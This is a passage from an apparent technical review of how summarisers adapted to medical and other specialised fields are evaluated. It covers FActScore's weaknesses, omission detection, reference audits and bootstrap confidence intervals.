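| Plus ROUGE reward | 49.5 | 63.2 | 55.7 | 73.3 |
| Plus factual reward | 48.0 | 65.9 | 52.9 | 75.4 |
| Plus both rewards | 49.3 | 64.5 | 54.7 | 74.8 |

The factual reward alone raised ROUGE-L slightly, by 1.4 and 0.7 points. The ROUGE reward alone raised factual F1 by about 70% as much as the factual reward did. Wording and facts were connected closely enough in these reports that training for one improved the other.

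Later work had similar results. Delbrouck and colleagues used F1-RadGraph as the reward for a model that writes findings directly from X-ray images, and ROUGE-L rose from 25.3 to 26.5. *Faithful AI in Medicine*, a review by Xie, Schenck and colleagues (2023), reports that the same kind of reward in summarisation models raised ROUGE-L by 0.28% to 0.5% and the RadGraph score by 2.28% to 4.96%. *FactReranker* (2023) describes a system that generates several summaries and picks the one that best fits the medical facts it predicts for the impression. The review reports that this raised ROUGE-L by 1.5% and the RadGraph score by 4.84%.

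All these rewards and factual scores compare the summary with the reference, or with predictions of what the reference contains. This probably explains why ROUGE didn't fall here, whereas it usually fell when researchers trained news summarisers for consistency with the article. A model that learns to report the same conditions as the radiologist will tend to use more of the radiologist's words.

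### Doctors' preferences in the CLEVER study

In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues, 2025), doctors compared GPT-4o with medical models built by John Snow Labs, the company that ran the study. One task was to summarise clinical texts written for the study. On factuality, the doctors preferred the company's 8-billion-parameter model in 47% of cases and GPT-4o in 25%, and rated them equal in 22%. The smaller model also led on clinical relevance (48% to 25%) and conciseness (42% to 25%).

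The result only weakly supports the claim that a small adapted model can be more accurate than a large general one. The doctors didn't know which model had written each summary, but their agreement on factuality was poor. The intraclass correlation for a single rater was between −0.10 and 0.14, where 1 means perfect agreement. The doctors' independence is also unclear, because the paper describes them as "employees of our organization" in one place and as external contractors in another.

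Kocaman and colleagues defined factuality to include agreement with established medical knowledge as well as consistency with the source. They also report no ROUGE or BLEU scores, so the study can't show whether overlap and accuracy rose together.

### Fine-tuning with retrieved passages

BioLaySumm is a competition to summarise biomedical research for readers without specialist training. For the 2025 edition, Lin and Yu (*LaySummX at BioLaySumm*, 2025) used each article's abstract to find five related passages in its main text. They fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B with LoRA to turn the abstract and these passages into a lay summary, using published lay summaries from the journals PLOS and eLife as training data. They compared the adapted model with its base model on both overlap with the reference summaries and consistency with the source, which the radiology studies did not do.

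| Dataset | System | ROUGE | BLEU | AlignScore | SummaC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLOS | Base model | 0.302 | 6.6 | 0.789 | 0.604 |
| | With retrieval | 0.311 | 6.4 | 0.772 | 0.597 |
| | With LoRA | 0.313 | 8.1 | 0.796 | 0.661 |
| | With both | 0.368 | 13.2 | 0.891 | 0.833 |
| eLife | Base model | 0.194 | 1.0 | 0.817 | 0.559 |
| | With retrieval | 0.236 | 1.6 | 0.768 | 0.482 |
| | With LoRA | 0.228 | 1.3 | 0.810 | 0.590 |
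| | With both | 0.309 | 4.9 | 0.819 | 0.541 |

On PLOS, the combined system improved every score much more than either method alone. Lin and Yu suggest that the passages contain facts that appear in the reference summaries but not in the abstracts. During training, the model could take these facts from its input instead of learning to guess them. On eLife, overlap scores rose just as clearly, but AlignScore barely changed and SummaC fell slightly.

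The prompt also affected the results. Lin and Yu tried four prompts, each putting more emphasis on readability and less on accuracy than the one before. The next table shows how adding LoRA to the system with retrieval changed the scores.

| Prompt | PLOS: ROUGE | PLOS: AlignScore | eLife: ROUGE | eLife: AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (accuracy) | 0.311 → 0.368 | 0.772 → 0.891 | 0.236 → 0.309 | 0.768 → 0.819 |
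| 2 | 0.314 → 0.349 | 0.748 → 0.775 | 0.264 → 0.289 | 0.780 → 0.717 |
| 3 | 0.309 → 0.360 | 0.701 → 0.760 | 0.274 → 0.296 | 0.742 → 0.730 |
| 4 (readability) | 0.297 → 0.343 | 0.595 → 0.632 | 0.277 → 0.306 | 0.737 → 0.640 |

On PLOS, fine-tuning raised both ROUGE and AlignScore with every prompt. On eLife, it raised ROUGE every time but lowered AlignScore with three of the four prompts. The same model and method can therefore produce either pattern, depending on the reference summaries and the instructions. The difference may arise because eLife's lay summaries, which editors write, differ more from the article's wording than those in PLOS, but Lin and Yu didn't test this.

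In the final test, the adapted model had an AlignScore of 0.880, compared with 0.675 for GPT-4. The difference in prompts favoured the adapted model, because its prompt stressed accuracy and GPT-4's stressed readability. GPT-3.5 scored 0.805 with the accuracy prompt.

### What the successful cases may have in common

A radiologist's impression mostly restates or interprets the findings, whereas discharge instructions often contain details missing from the hospital course. This could explain the better results in radiology, but none of the radiology studies varied how well the findings supported the reference summaries. Lin and Yu came closest to testing the idea by giving the model more of the source during fine-tuning, which raised AlignScore from 0.796 to 0.891 on PLOS but only from 0.810 to 0.819 on eLife.

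Short outputs may also help, since they offer fewer opportunities for error. *An open-source fine-tuned large language model for radiological impression generation* reports that its model received its highest ratings for clinical accuracy on shorter impressions and urgent findings. Short impressions often belong to simpler cases, however, so brevity may not be the cause. Nor is brevity enough by itself, because models trained on XSum's one-sentence summaries add unsupported details to most of the summaries they generate.

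Zhang and colleagues argue that the limited range of facts in radiology reports makes automatic checking feasible. It may also make models more accurate, but that is conjecture, and the field's narrow vocabulary can hide failure behind stock phrases. *Deep learning and abstractive summarisation for radiological reports* (Benzoni, Langhals and colleagues, 2025) used chest X-ray reports in which the median impression had six tokens and about 63% of the impressions simply reported no abnormality. Early in its training, one model reached a ROUGE-1 of 0.457 while writing almost nothing but such statements or empty text. It was no better at separating normal from abnormal cases than a program that always answers "normal".

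Factual rewards are the only feature that researchers tested by training the same model with and without it, though they measured the benefit against the references. A model can do well without such rewards, since LLM-RadSum had only supervised fine-tuning. However, LLM-RadSum was trained on almost a million reports, while each adapter that lost consistency in the study by Afzal and colleagues was trained on at most 1,000 documents. The amount of data could explain part of the difference in results, but this is also untested. Benzoni and colleagues varied the number of training reports but compared the models' output only with the references.

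## How accurate FActScore is on medical text

A summary can get a lower FActScore without being less consistent with its source document, because the score also depends on where the checker looks for evidence, how it splits the sentences and how many facts the summary contains. These effects matter most when the difference is small, as when the medical adapter tested by Afzal and colleagues scored 0.017 below its base model. A related study, *FActBench* (Afzal, Vladika and Matthes, 2025), applied four checkers to medical texts. For the same summaries, the share of facts they accepted ranged from 55% to 97%.

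### Four checkers and the experts' ratings

FActBench has four tasks. Six language models summarised 1,000 medical articles from PubMed and wrote lay summaries of 1,000 articles from PLOS journals. They also answered 1,130 biomedical questions twice, once with relevant passages and once from memory. The models were GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and Gemma 2 9B. A program split each text into atomic facts, which the four checkers then judged:

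- The baseline was FActScore with Wikipedia as its only knowledge source.
- The chain-of-thought checker was an adapted FActScore that prompts GPT-4o mini to reason in writing before it gives a verdict. It compared each fact with the source document first, then compared the rejected facts with Wikipedia.
- The entailment checker followed the same two steps with DeBERTa-v3, a much smaller entailment model.
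- Unanimous voting accepted a fact only if both the chain-of-thought checker and the entailment checker accepted it.

Eight people with a medical background rated the factual correctness of 80 texts, 20 per task, on a scale from 1 to 100. Two of them rated each text, using both the source article and Wikipedia. The table compares their average ratings with the checkers' scores.

| Task | Baseline | Chain of thought | Entailment | Unanimous voting | Experts |
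|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 54.8 | 96.9 | 85.4 | 83.5 | 84.0 |
| Lay summaries | 52.5 | 97.6 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 88.7 |
| Answers with passages | 38.4 | 100.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 87.3 |
| Answers from memory | 71.3 | 88.2 | 31.6 | 31.3 | 62.7 |

For summaries, the baseline's score was 29 points below the experts' and the chain-of-thought checker's was 13 points above it, while unanimous voting almost matched the experts. For answers from memory, the baseline came closest to the experts' score, and unanimous voting was 31 points below it.

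Afzal and colleagues conclude that unanimous voting correlates best with expert judgment, but they compare only averages and report no correlation coefficient. A checker can match the experts' average while rejecting different facts. The two checkers behind the vote rejected mostly different facts from each other. For summaries, the chain-of-thought checker rejected 3.1% of the facts and the entailment checker 14.6%, but the averages imply that both rejected only 1.2%. The chain-of-thought checker therefore accepted about nine in ten of the facts that the entailment checker rejected, and the entailment checker almost entirely determined the result of the vote.

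The experts' 84.0 is also a rating of whole texts, not a share of supported facts. The two measures can differ widely. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025), two clinicians judged 97 of 104 model-written discharge summaries to be consistent with the patients' records, yet the reported counts imply that about a quarter of the individual statements were unsupported. The ratings in FActBench are good evidence that the baseline is far too low for summaries, but they aren't precise enough to show whether 83.5 or 85.4 is closer to the truth, especially with only 20 summaries.

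### Why the baseline rejected so many correct facts

The baseline checked each summary against Wikipedia, not against the article that the model had summarised. FActScore takes the title of a Wikipedia article and retrieves passages from that article, and in FActBench a language model could choose the title. Wikipedia's article on a disease is unlikely to say how many patients died in a particular trial, so a summary that reports the number correctly loses points. The baseline's 54.8% therefore mostly reflects what Wikipedia covers and is a poor measure of how well the summaries match their sources.

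The adapter study also calls its metric FActScore and reports medical scores near 0.95. Its scores for the unadapted Llama 3 models closely match FActBench's scores for Llama 3.1 when the chain-of-thought checker uses only the source article.

| Model size | Adapter study, "FActScore" | FActBench, chain of thought with article only | FActBench, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 95.9 | 95.3 | 44.0 |
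| 70B | 96.4 | 96.5 | 50.1 |

The two studies also share a lead author, a similar medical prompt and a limit of 256 tokens per summary. The adapter study very probably used the adapted FActScore with the source article, which supports reading its scores as measures of factual consistency. But this kind of checker missed errors in FActBench. If it did so in the adapter study too, the adapters could have reduced consistency more than reported.

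Rechecking rejected facts against Wikipedia changes what the score measures, because a true statement can then pass even if the source document doesn't contain it. The recheck can raise the score but not lower it. GPT-4o mini's chain-of-thought score for summaries rose only from 95.8 to 96.8, but its score for answers with passages reportedly rose from 25.4 to 97.3. The second rise is hard to explain, because the baseline found support in Wikipedia for only 19.4% of the facts in these answers, so the two sources together should have supported at most 44.8%.

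In the results for the source document alone, some scores for unanimous voting are also higher than the stricter checker's, which is impossible. For GPT-4o mini's summaries, the reported 86.6 is the average of the two checkers' scores. The comparison with experts uses the results with both knowledge sources, which don't have this problem.

### Errors in splitting, retrieval and judgment

Even with the right knowledge source, the score depends on how finely the program splits the text. *Molecular Facts* (2024) reports that different methods produced between 20.2 and 32.9 facts per biography on average. In one of its examples, an athlete was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. A program could keep this as one fact or split it into the medal, the event and the year. If a text has ten such statements and one has the wrong year, the score is 9/10 (0.90) when the program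 keeps them whole and 29/30 (0.97) when it splits each into three.

Splitting can also remove the part of a statement that is wrong. *FactEHR* (2024), a dataset for checking clinical notes, gives the example of a note saying that a pleural effusion, or fluid around the lung, had increased since the last scan. The split facts keep the effusion but drop the increase. If a summary reported an increase when the effusion had shrunk, the checker would accept "there is a pleural effusion" and miss the error. Splitting can also make a correct statement fail the check. For example, "the dose was 5 mg" may fail because the name of the drug ended up in another fact. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tests a remedy, which is to check each atomic fact again with the full original claim as context.

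Long documents add retrieval errors. The articles in FActBench averaged about 3,050 words for the summary task and 6,700 for the lay summary task. A checker that reads only selected passages may miss the evidence, especially if it is spread across several passages. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) divide long hospital records into sections and accept a fact only if a single section fully supports it. A correct statement that a drug was stopped on a certain date can fail this check if one note names the drug and another gives the date.

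The checking model must also handle specialist language. A small entailment model may not treat "myocardial infarction" and "heart attack" as equivalent. FActBench doesn't measure this problem separately, but the entailment checker accepted more facts in lay summaries than in technical ones, so plain wording did not obviously cause problems. Zeba and colleagues expect their own checker to be less reliable for rare cancers, children's metabolic disorders and transplant patients.

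A large language model used as a checker knows more medical vocabulary, but it may rely on its own knowledge instead of the source. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) tested GPT-4o mini on Wikipedia articles altered to contradict known facts. The model rated a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases. With accurate articles, it preferred the unsupported summary in only 0.2%. The same bias could lead a checker to accept a summary that repeats established medical practice when the trial being summarised contradicts it.

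FActScore counts all facts equally, so a 20-fact summary whose only error is a dose ten times too high scores 0.95, while a much safer one with two wrong ward names scores 0.90.

### Short summaries and the length penalty

FActScore measures only precision, so a summary's length can change its score. If 9 of a summary's 10 facts have support, the score is 0.90. If 19 of 20 do, it is 0.95, although both summaries contain one unsupported fact. A summary that consists of one supported fact scores 1.00, even though it leaves out nearly everything. Min and colleagues found that later statements in a biography were less accurate than earlier ones, which further favours short texts.

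The program released with FActScore includes a length penalty that isn't part of the published formula. If a text has $n$ atomic facts and the threshold is $\gamma$, the program multiplies the text's share of supported facts by:

$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } n > \gamma \\ e^{\,1 - \gamma/n} & \text{if } n \le \gamma \end{cases}$$

The default threshold is 10 facts, and setting it to 0 turns the penalty off. The formula has the same form as BLEU's brevity penalty, but it compares the number of facts in the text with a fixed threshold instead of comparing the text's length with that of a reference.

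*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) describes another correction, introduced by a system called SAFE. The user chooses a desired number of facts, $K$. Recall is the number of supported facts divided by $K$, capped at 1, and the final score, F1@K, combines recall with precision. The table applies both corrections to the examples above and to a summary with five supported facts.

| Supported facts | FActScore without penalty | FActScore with penalty | F1@K with K = 20 |
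|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.0001 | 0.10 |

Both corrections stop very short summaries from getting high scores, but neither measures whether the facts are important, so twenty trivial facts would still earn full marks. Choosing $K$ is also a matter of judgment, which is why Liu and colleagues report precision alone.

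A paper that reports FActScore should therefore state whether it used the penalty. The adapter study doesn't, which makes its largest result, the fall from 0.977 to 0.891 in news, harder to interpret. Without the penalty, shorter summaries alone could hardly explain so large a fall. With it, the score would drop to about 0.89 if one in seven of the adapter's summaries contained only five facts, all supported, and the rest had more than ten facts and were as accurate as the base model's. This could have happened, because the adapter learned from references of 29 tokens. However, the science adapter learned from even shorter references and still scored 0.949, so if the penalty was on, very few of its summaries can have contained so few facts.

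### Raising a score without correcting anything

Ramprasad and Wallace tested whether harmless changes to a summary affect automatic factuality scores. They tested six metrics, including AlignScore and a version of SummaC, but not FActScore. Adding an empty phrase such as "the document discusses" raised the scores of AlignScore, SummaC and two other metrics by 0.10 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as correcting real errors did. This gain was often larger than the difference in score between summaries by large models, such as GPT-4, and those by much smaller ones.

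Rewording also changed some scores. MiniCheck and UniEval, two models trained to evaluate text, often gave a sentence a lower score when it expressed the same meaning with a negation. Direct ratings by GPT-4o mini were more stable and rose reliably when someone corrected an error. However, GPT-4 wrote the rewordings that were meant to keep the meaning, so a few may have changed it.

Fine-tuning changes the style of all of an adapted model's summaries, so any effect of style on the score would not average out. An effect of 0.10 to 0.15 is larger than any change in AlignScore that Lin and Yu found when they fine-tuned a model on lay summaries from eLife. It is smaller than the rise from 0.62 to 0.87 that Ye and colleagues achieved with BART on news, so style alone is less likely to explain that rise.

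Because FActScore is the proportion of a summary's facts that are supported, adding trivial but supported facts can also inflate it. If 9 of a summary's 10 facts are supported, adding ten such facts raises its score from 0.90 to 0.95 without correcting the error.

### Proposed replacements for FActScore

TriQua divides a statement into a core fact and its qualifiers, such as a time or a condition. This is meant to keep each fact's context while allowing partial credit. In one example, the statement gives France's population as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. If only the year is wrong, TriQua counts two of the three parts as supported, whereas a checker that treats the statement as a single fact gives it no credit.

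Liu and colleagues tested TriQua's scoring on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, not on clinical text. The scores had a correlation of about 0.9 with human scores, but the average error per biography was 8 percentage points, only slightly less than that of two similar methods. Partial credit could also be misleading in medicine, where a correct drug with a wrong dose would count as half right.

Zeba and colleagues check summaries with fixed rules instead of a generative language model. Their program converts the summary and the patient's record into short statements, each with a clinical item, an attribute, a value and a time. It pairs each statement in the summary with the most similar one in the record and applies the rules to the pair. For example, it rejects a creatinine level of 1.2 mg/dL if the level in the record is 2.1.

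In a test on 3,786 statements, FActScore accepted 82% of the supported ones but also 31% of the unsupported ones. The published figures imply that 43% of its rejections were wrong. It still accepted 69% of all statements, fairly close to the 75% that were actually supported, because its wrong acceptances partly offset its wrong rejections. An average can therefore look accurate even when a fifth of the individual verdicts are wrong.

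The published test of the separate rules is less convincing. Removing the rule for numbers reportedly lowered the share of supported statements that the program accepted from 82% to 66%. But that rule can only reject statements, so removing it can't make the program accept fewer.

Dua and colleagues address omissions with FairSumEval, which compares the doctor's discharge summary, the model's summary and the notes available to the model. For every fact in either summary, a language model judges whether the notes support it and whether the other summary contains it. This separates supported facts that the model left out from facts that were not in the notes. The table shows results for 200 hospital admissions.

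| | Llama-3.3-70B | Med42-v2-70B, a medical model |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in the model's summaries | 10,417 | 11,900 |
| Share supported by the notes | 65.4% | 63.5% |
| Share of the doctors' supported facts that the model included | 33% | 43% |

The general model had a slightly higher share of supported facts, which is what FActScore measures. But the medical model left out fewer of the supported facts that the doctors had included. It also wrote more supported facts that the doctors had left out, which may or may not be useful.

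FairSumEval also reports that the notes supported only 18.8% of the facts in the doctors' summaries. This figure is probably too low, because a single section had to support every detail. For the general model, ROUGE-L correlated at 0.49 with agreement on unsupported facts but only 0.10 with agreement on supported ones. For BLEU, the correlations were 0.43 and 0.04. On these summaries, a higher overlap score was therefore a better sign that the model had matched details missing from the notes than that it had summarised the notes well.

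### When shared errors cancel out

An inaccurate checker can still compare two models fairly if it makes the same errors with both. Suppose it accepts a supported fact with probability $s$ and an unsupported one with probability $u$. If the true share of supported facts is $p$, the expected score $q$ is:

$$q = s\,p + u\,(1 - p) = u + (s - u)\,p$$

For two models with the same $s$ and $u$, the difference between their scores is:

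$$q_1 - q_2 = (s - u)(p_1 - p_2)$$

As long as $s$ is larger than $u$, the more consistent model gets the higher score, but the difference between the scores is smaller than the true difference. With the rates Zeba and colleagues report, 0.82 and 0.31, a true difference of 10 percentage points would appear as about 5.

The argument fails if the checker treats the two models' summaries differently. The table shows an example from FActBench, with scores for summaries of medical articles, both from the Wikipedia baseline and from the two checkers when they used only the source article.

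| Model | Baseline | Chain of thought | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.5 | 84.6 | 72.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.3 | 95.8 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.1 | 96.5 | 84.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 49.7 | 95.2 | 87.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1 | 95.8 | 82.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.0 | 95.3 | 87.8 |

Gemma ranks first on the baseline but last on both checks against the source. The baseline and entailment checker rankings are nearly opposite, with a correlation of −0.71. One possible reason is that Gemma added more general medical background, which Wikipedia supports and the article doesn't. A model that kept to the trial's own results would then do worse on the baseline because it followed its source more closely.

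Checking against the source removes this bias, but fine-tuning also changes a summary's length, vocabulary and sentence structure, which can affect how FActScore splits the summary into facts and checks them. In the adapter study, if the checker recognised supported facts only about two percentage points less often in the adapted model's summaries, the medical adapter's deficit of 0.017 would appear without any real loss of consistency. The news adapter's deficit would require a difference of about nine points, which is less likely unless the length penalty also played a part.

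## How to evaluate a summariser adapted to a specialised field

To find out whether adaptation has made a summariser less factually consistent, an evaluator needs to score its summaries against the source documents as well as the reference summaries. The evaluator also needs to score the base model's summaries of the same documents, because only that comparison isolates the effect of adaptation.

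### Which scores and models to compare

The table gives the fact counts behind the FairSumEval results that Dua and colleagues report for Llama-3.3-70B's discharge summaries.

| Where the fact appears | Supported by the notes | No support found |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' summaries, and matched by the model | 2,091 | 516 |
| Doctors' summaries only | 4,210 | 26,705 |
| Model's summaries only | 3,574 | 2,657 |

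An overlap metric doesn't distinguish between the two columns. It penalises the model for omitting every fact in the middle row, although most of them have no basis in the notes. It also penalises the 3,574 supported additions and the 2,657 unsupported ones equally.

Some manual evaluations make the same mistake. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, which studies discharge instructions, defines a hallucination as clinical information that the reference neither contains nor implies. Under that definition, all 3,574 supported additions would be hallucinations.

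Similarity to the reference and factuality should be reported as separate scores. *Abstracts or full text?* (2026), a study of biomedical lay summaries, averages eleven metrics, of which four measure similarity to the reference, four readability and three factuality. If an adapted model gained 0.10 on each similarity metric and lost 0.13 on each factuality metric, with readability unchanged, its average would still rise slightly.

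Besides the base model, the comparison should include a larger general model, since an organisation could use one instead. All the models should have the same prompt, length limit and decoding method, because each can change both scores. Evaluators should also test a general model with a few examples in its prompt, which may supply the house style without any training.

### Two studies that added other judgements to ROUGE

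In *AdaptEval* (2024), Afzal and colleagues had GPT-4 rate summaries of 25 scientific and 25 medical papers. The ratings below use a scale of 1 to 5, and the ROUGE scores are for the full test sets.

| Model | Science: ROUGE | Science: field's language | Science: coherence | Medicine: ROUGE | Medicine: field's language | Medicine: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, two examples | 20.9 | 4.20 | 3.80 | 21.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
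| Llama 2 70B, two examples | 23.0 | 3.96 | 3.20 | 22.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 25.3–25.5 | 3.48 | 2.08 | 25.8–26.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| PEGASUS-X, fine-tuned | 28.1 | 3.88 | 2.88 | 31.2 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

In science, the fine-tuned models scored highest on ROUGE, but GPT-4 and the two human experts rated both prompted models higher. In medicine, GPT-4 rated the fine-tuned models' use of the field's language higher, but an average of exactly 1.0 means that all 25 summaries got the lowest possible rating, so GPT-4 may not have worked properly as a judge there. Because nobody assessed factual consistency, the study shows only that other kinds of evaluation can disagree with ROUGE, not that fine-tuning added errors.

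ROUGE also did not reflect a change in vocabulary. When the researchers increased the number of scientific training examples from 1,000 to 10,000, the fine-tuned Llama's ROUGE stayed at about 25, while the share of the field's common vocabulary in its summaries fell from 33% to 27%.

In *Domain Adaptation for Multi-document Summarisation*, Hewapathirana, de Silva and colleagues (2025) found that an adapted model scored higher than general models on both ROUGE and ratings by a language-model judge. They fine-tuned PRIMERA, a model for summarising several documents at once, on systematic reviews of medical studies. Its ROUGE-1 rose from 12.8 to 33.0, while the best of four general models reached 18.7. The judge rated 50 summaries per model from 0 to 1, and PRIMERA averaged 0.345, compared with 0.285 for the best general model.

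The researchers did not test for significance because the sample was small. A rough calculation from their standard deviations gives the difference of 0.060 a standard error of about 0.021, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The design has other gaps. The general models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the judge did not rate PRIMERA before fine-tuning. Three medical experts rated PRIMERA's summaries and the references, but apparently not the general models' summaries.

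### Counting facts and omissions

An evaluator should report the number of facts in a summary alongside the share supported by the source, to show whether a model has raised that share by writing less. Omissions need their own measure. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) concludes from several studies that models omit required content more often than they state something false, and that omissions are more dangerous clinically. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite three audits of AI-written consultation notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors.

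Asking a language model whether anything is missing does not work well. Fox, of the AI evaluation company Composo, and colleagues made pairs of notes that differed by a single error. They counted how often a judge with access to the transcript scored the flawed note lower. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered statements, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Guessing would give 0.50. The researchers' explanation is that an omission leaves no text for the judge to check.

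The model detected omissions better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 25% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete notes, and another flagged 37% and 6.2%. Both versions still missed most of the notes with omissions, so people need to check a sample.

A specialised detector can point reviewers to likely omissions. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed the ten most likely omissions that a detector had found in each of 25 model-written hospital summaries. At least one clinician considered 56% of these clinically meaningful, compared with 33% for a language-model pipeline. Both clinicians considered the omission meaningful in only 28% of cases for the detector and 7% for the pipeline, so judging which omissions matter is partly subjective.

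### Checking the references and choosing a checkpoint

An evaluator should check a sample of the reference summaries against their source documents before training on the summaries or scoring against them. Fox and colleagues examined 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections and found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every note. The two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 such discrepancies per note. Missing facts were the most common problem in the collection with the higher average, so a model trained on such notes could learn to omit facts as well as invent them.

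A sample of 50 references is enough to recognise a serious problem. If half contain an unsupported statement, the 95% confidence interval for the share in the whole collection is about 36% to 64%. If none do, the true share is probably below 6%. If the audit finds many errors, repairing the references may help. *ASCRIBE* (2026), a study of Thai clinical notes, describes using a language model to check every statement in the draft references against the transcript before fine-tuning. The model removed unsupported statements and restored important findings the draft had omitted.

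Consistency should also influence the choice of checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. Errors can become more common while ROUGE is still rising, as happened when BART was trained on XSum, and the adapter study's published rankings appear to be based only on overlap. A simple procedure is to reject every checkpoint whose supported share is lower than the base model's by more than a fixed margin, then choose among the rest by coverage and overlap. The final test needs documents that were not used to choose the checkpoint.

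### Having specialists mark errors by severity

FActScore gives all errors equal weight, so specialists should also mark individual errors and grade their severity. Their overall preference is not enough, because readers can like inaccurate summaries, as the law students did with summaries of Supreme Court opinions.

*LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* provides a suitable scheme for texts addressed to cancer patients. It classifies errors by type (factual errors, omissions, noise and language errors) and severity (minor, major and critical). It does not treat every addition as an error, because patients need explanations that a specialist's report leaves out, such as definitions of medical terms. Additions such as an invented dose are still errors.

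Graders need written criteria for judging how important a detail is. Fox and colleagues found that two language models grading the same details without such criteria agreed hardly more than by chance (Cohen's kappa 0.18). With a written guide, two models reached 0.66, although these were different models grading a different set of details. Two clinicians later applied the guide to 32 findings in total. Their grades matched the original assessment for 25 findings and differed by one grade for the other seven.

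Average scores can hide the most serious errors. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reviewers of 100 encounters found that errors had a low potential for harm on average, which doesn't rule out a few dangerous ones. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* recommends that a safety-critical omission cap a summary's score, so that good performance elsewhere can't offset it.

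### What 100 documents can show

A reader can roughly estimate the confidence intervals missing from the adapter study by assuming how much the difference in FActScore between the adapted and base models varies from document to document. If its standard deviation $s$ is 0.10 and the number of documents $n$ is 100, the standard error of the average difference is:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{0.10}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.010$$

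A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side.

| Field | Fall in FActScore | Fall in standard errors | 95% interval for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.086 | 8.6 | 0.066 to 0.106 |
| Science | 0.025 | 2.5 | 0.005 to 0.045 |
| Medicine | 0.017 | 1.7 | −0.003 to 0.037 |
| Law | 0.009 | 0.9 | −0.011 to 0.029 |

Under this assumption, chance could easily explain the fall in law but not the one in news, and medicine is borderline. The four results together are somewhat stronger evidence than the weakest ones alone, since chance would produce falls in all four fields only once in 16 times.

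The assumed standard deviation of 0.10 for the difference between two summaries' scores is plausible. If each summary has 10 facts and each fact independently has a 95% chance of being supported, the standard deviation of one summary's score is $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05 / 10} = 0.069$, and that of the difference is $0.069 \times \sqrt{2}$, or 0.097. The exact value does not matter for the news result, because chance would be a reasonable explanation only if the standard deviation exceeded 0.44. But at 0.10, a study would need about 970 documents to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of 0.009.

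*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's performance on a fixed test set from its performance on the wider population of similar items. An organisation choosing a summariser usually needs to know about the wider population, because it cares about future documents. The standard error above measures uncertainty about performance on that population, provided the test documents resemble those the model will receive.

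### A paired bootstrap over documents

With the scores for each document, an evaluator doesn't have to assume a standard deviation. A paired bootstrap estimates the uncertainty from the data:

1. For each document, subtract the base model's score from the adapted model's.
2. Draw as many documents as the test set contains, putting each one back after drawing it. Some documents will appear more than once and others not at all.
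3. Calculate the average difference for this draw.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages form the confidence interval.

Suppose five documents have differences of −0.20, −0.10, 0, 0 and +0.10, which average −0.04. A draw that contains the first document twice and leaves out the second averages −0.06. A draw that contains the second document once, the third twice and the last twice averages +0.02. If many draws average above zero, the data don't establish a loss.

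Pairing matters because a difficult document tends to lower both models' scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes this shared effect. The evaluator should draw whole documents rather than single facts, since errors within one summary are often related. For BLEU, the evaluator recalculates the score on each set of drawn documents instead of averaging per-document scores. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) uses a paired bootstrap to compare summarisers on 100 annotated summaries, the same number as in each field of the adapter study.

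The interval does not cover every source of uncertainty. Retraining the adapter with another random seed could give a different result, and a checker that treats the two models' styles differently would bias every draw in the same direction.

An interval that includes zero also doesn't prove that adaptation did no harm. To claim that, an evaluator has to set a margin in advance for the largest acceptable loss. *Concise-9B* (2026), a paper on shortening a model's reasoning, treats two systems as equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for their difference lies within such a margin. For the legal adapter, the 90% interval for the fall runs from −0.007 to 0.025, so the adapter would pass with a margin of 0.03 but not 0.02.

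### What competitions and official guidance ask for in 2026

Organisers of shared tasks have begun to measure more than overlap, but they still rank systems mainly by similarity to references. *Overview of BioASQ 2026* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to summarise clinical case reports in 15 languages, which added a language-model judge to ROUGE and BERTScore. In English, the leading team scored 0.44 for ROUGE-1, 0.73 for faithfulness and 0.83 for completeness. The runner-up had a lower ROUGE-1 (0.38) but scored higher for faithfulness (0.76) and completeness (0.94).

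The judge's scores are hard to interpret. The overview describes the whole evaluation as a comparison with the reference summaries and doesn't mention giving the judge the source. The judge also gave every listed team a fluency score between 0.68 and 0.71, so it may not distinguish well between systems.

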